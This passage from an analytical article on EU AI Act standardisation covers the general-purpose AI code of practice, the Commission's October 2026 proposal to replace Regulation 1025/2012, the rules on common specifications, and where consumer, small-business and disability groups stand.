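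That chapter covers models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. It names four risks that every signatory must examine:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Each company then sets its own criteria for how much of each risk is acceptable, usually as tiers of model capability, and adds a safety margin. It commits to going ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must send the AI Office its safety framework and a report on the model.

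The company therefore makes the first decision on how much systemic risk society should accept. The AI Office can question that decision, and under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Public bodies can thus intervene after seeing the company's reasoning, which gives them more power than authorities have under the risk management draft, where the provider's criteria come with a presumption in their favour. But there is no agreed level of acceptable risk to enforce, so a public body must first justify one. Palumbo's objection that such choices belong to Parliament and the Council applies to the code as well as to the duty behind it.

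The code is also easier to read and criticise than a JTC 21 draft, because the experts' names, the drafts and the final text are public and free. But not everyone had equal access to the drafting. In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants had much less access.

As of late October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models, so it could not write common specifications for them under Article 41 either.

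### The October 2026 proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission announced a new regulation to replace Regulation 1025/2012, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission expects the reform to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. That would change little for AI, because four years from the first request of May 2023 is May 2027, when the logging standard is due anyway.

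Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, an analysis for the open-source group OpenForum Europe, lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for the revision. The Commission stated different priorities. At a hearing in March 2026, Guillaume Roty, the head of its standards policy unit, called the revision a core element of the Competitiveness Compass, the Commission's economic strategy. The EESC, the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, summarised the hearing in *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026).

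The table shows how the main measures relate to the delegation problem. Most come from EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The measure to publish participants comes from *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026), by the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ.

| Measure | Effect on the delegation problem |
|---|---|
| Clearer deadlines for requested standards | Makes it easier to show that a standard is late, but leaves less time to notice political choices |
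| Common specifications as a "targeted fallback" | Keeps a public alternative, but only after the private route has failed |
| Technical work by other standards organisations, for urgent or specialised needs | Ends the dependence on the existing bodies, but gives more outside bodies the same kind of power |
| Use of external technical specifications, under conditions | Depends on how closely the Commission examines each text |
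| Interim deliverables that support conformity | Could give a text legal weight before the final standard exists |
| Duties to ensure effective participation by small firms, civil society, academia and public authorities | Brings in more views, without changing who makes the choice |
| A published list of those who take part in each standard | Would help settle the dispute over who sits in JTC 21 |
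| Free access through dedicated repositories | Puts the Court's ruling on access into legislation |

The proposal addresses the openness problem best. In 2025 the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it did not hold information on participants' affiliations. A public list of participants would provide that information if it included employers and consultants' clients. The repositories would let people read the cited texts without requesting each one, but they would not include minutes or a record of why a committee chose one limit over another.

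None of the measures EUbusiness describes requires the Commission to settle political choices in its requests or bars a standards body from making them. EUbusiness also mentions no duty to give reasons for a disputed clause. Even if consumer groups and unions attended every meeting, a committee could still decide how many applicants go unchecked, and the Commission could cite the resulting standard without explaining why it agreed.

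The October 2025 fast track already defers enquiry comments to the next edition. If an interim deliverable also supports conformity, providers could build products around a level that nobody outside the working group has had a chance to oppose. The Commission could reduce this risk by limiting interim deliverables to test methods and formats.

Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal. The Commission proposed the present regulation on 1 June 2011, and the legislators adopted it on 25 October 2012, nearly 17 months later. At the same pace, the new one would become law around the start of March 2028, three months after the Annex III rules start to apply. The first AI standards will almost certainly be adopted under the present regulation.

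### Two procedures for common specifications

In May 2025 the Commission had already proposed extending common specifications to other product laws in its Omnibus IV package. The accompanying staff paper (European Commission, 2025) lists 13 directives and seven regulations that would change, including those on lifts, machinery and pleasure craft. The AI Act is not among them. Under the package, the Commission could adopt common specifications where harmonised standards do not exist or are not sufficient. It could also do so where the need is urgent, which is not a ground in Article 41 of the AI Act.

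Kreab's *Is standardization too important to be left to standardizers?*, a consultancy's commentary, points out that the Commission would be allowing itself to write common specifications wherever the existing system does not deliver. Member states wanted tighter wording. Comments from 14 of them, collected by the Council of the EU in June 2025, include a demand that the new articles follow the models in the laws on toys, machinery, batteries and ecodesign. They also include a request that market surveillance rules cover products that fail because the common specification itself was defective, which matters as much for software. Negotiators were still comparing the Commission, Parliament and Council texts in March 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026).

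The October proposal contains a different procedure from Omnibus IV, and ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ criticises this difference as a source of fragmentation. For example, the manufacturer of a lift with an AI safety component could face common specifications adopted on different grounds under the lift rules and the AI Act. Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) had warned of this in *Common Specifications*, which calls coordination between Omnibus IV and the wider reform essential.

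### What the interest groups want

The standards bodies dispute that they are to blame for slow standards. In March 2026, members of the European Parliament discussing barriers to the single market with Stéphane Séjourné, an executive vice-president of the Commission, heard that a standard takes eight years on average. CEN and CENELEC's *Building Faster, Smarter European Standards for the Single Market* (2026) welcomed the political attention, contested that timeline and pointed to reforms already under way. The Commission itself used a figure of six years in October.

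Small-business groups want more influence inside the standards bodies, not a transfer of the work to Brussels. EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a press release from the small-business association SMEunited, warns that the proposal could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation. On 3 December, Small Business Standards (SBS) and EBC joined SMEunited in SBS, SMEunited and EBC's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), which welcomes the aims and asks for stronger representation. Their concern is reasonable, since most standards have nothing to do with EU law and a small manufacturer may care more about whether its parts fit a customer's machine. But it is not relevant to who should decide how much error an AI system may make. SBS also leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management, so it has an interest in keeping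 the drafting where it is.

Consumer groups have come closest to making the constitutional argument. BEUC, the umbrella body for European consumer organisations, argued in 2021, when the AI Act was still a bill, that harmonised standards should deal only with technical aspects and should not define or apply fundamental rights. BEUC and ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, later commissioned Micklitz's study with its "red lines" on the content of standards. The October measures would give consumers better access to meetings but would not set those limits.

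Disability groups have a particular reason to prefer a public decision-maker, because the EU is a party to the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which requires close consultation with disabled people's organisations on decisions that concern them. That duty binds the Commission when it writes a common specification, but CEN and CENELEC are not parties to the convention. The European Disability Forum, which campaigned for the accessibility duty now in Article 16 of the Act, has no category among the Annex III organisations, though ANEC covers accessibility as part of its consumer work. A limit on wrong rejections, or a rule on how many disabled people a test sample must include, affects the Forum's members directly.

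### Whether the Commission would do better

Defenders of the present system can object that a Commission rule may arrive later, rest on less knowledge and be no more open to the public. Experience under the medical devices law supports the first point. The law required the Commission to adopt common specifications for products such as coloured contact lenses and skin fillers by 26 May 2021, a date the legislature had already put back by a year. The Commission adopted them on 1 December 2022, 18 months late. JTC 21's delays are longer, but the Commission's record would do little to reassure a provider waiting for a rule on human oversight.

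The stronger objection concerns expertise. Companies supply most of the time, money and know-how behind European standards, as Kreab stresses, and the Commission blamed the AI delays on a shortage of technical experts. If it wrote the specifications itself, it would have to recruit from the same small pool or ask the same people for advice. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, has criticised common specifications since 2024. In *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, it calls for a more flexible system that keeps its proven principles.

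However, the objection concerns the drafting of technical detail, most of which could stay with JTC 21. Engineers know better than officials how to test reviewers, but they have no special knowledge of how many wrong rejections a society should tolerate. If the Commission set only the limits, it would need a justification it could defend in public and evidence about costs and errors, which the same engineers could supply.

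The Commission is more open than JTC 21 in some respects, though its committees meet in private and member states' representatives rarely explain their votes to the public. Unlike JTC 21, it must state reasons for an implementing act, publish the text free of charge in every official language, and follow EU rules on access to documents. It also normally publishes a draft for comment.

The Commission's rules could be less open to the public if it copied them from existing standards. Kommerskollegium notes that the copyright question for common specifications is still unresolved, so a specification built on ISO text might be hard to publish in full. Copying would also bring back the delegation problem. If officials took the monthly sample from a JTC 21 draft without examining it, the Commission would issue the rule, but the committee would still have decided that 97 wrongly rejected applicants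 a month could go without a correction.
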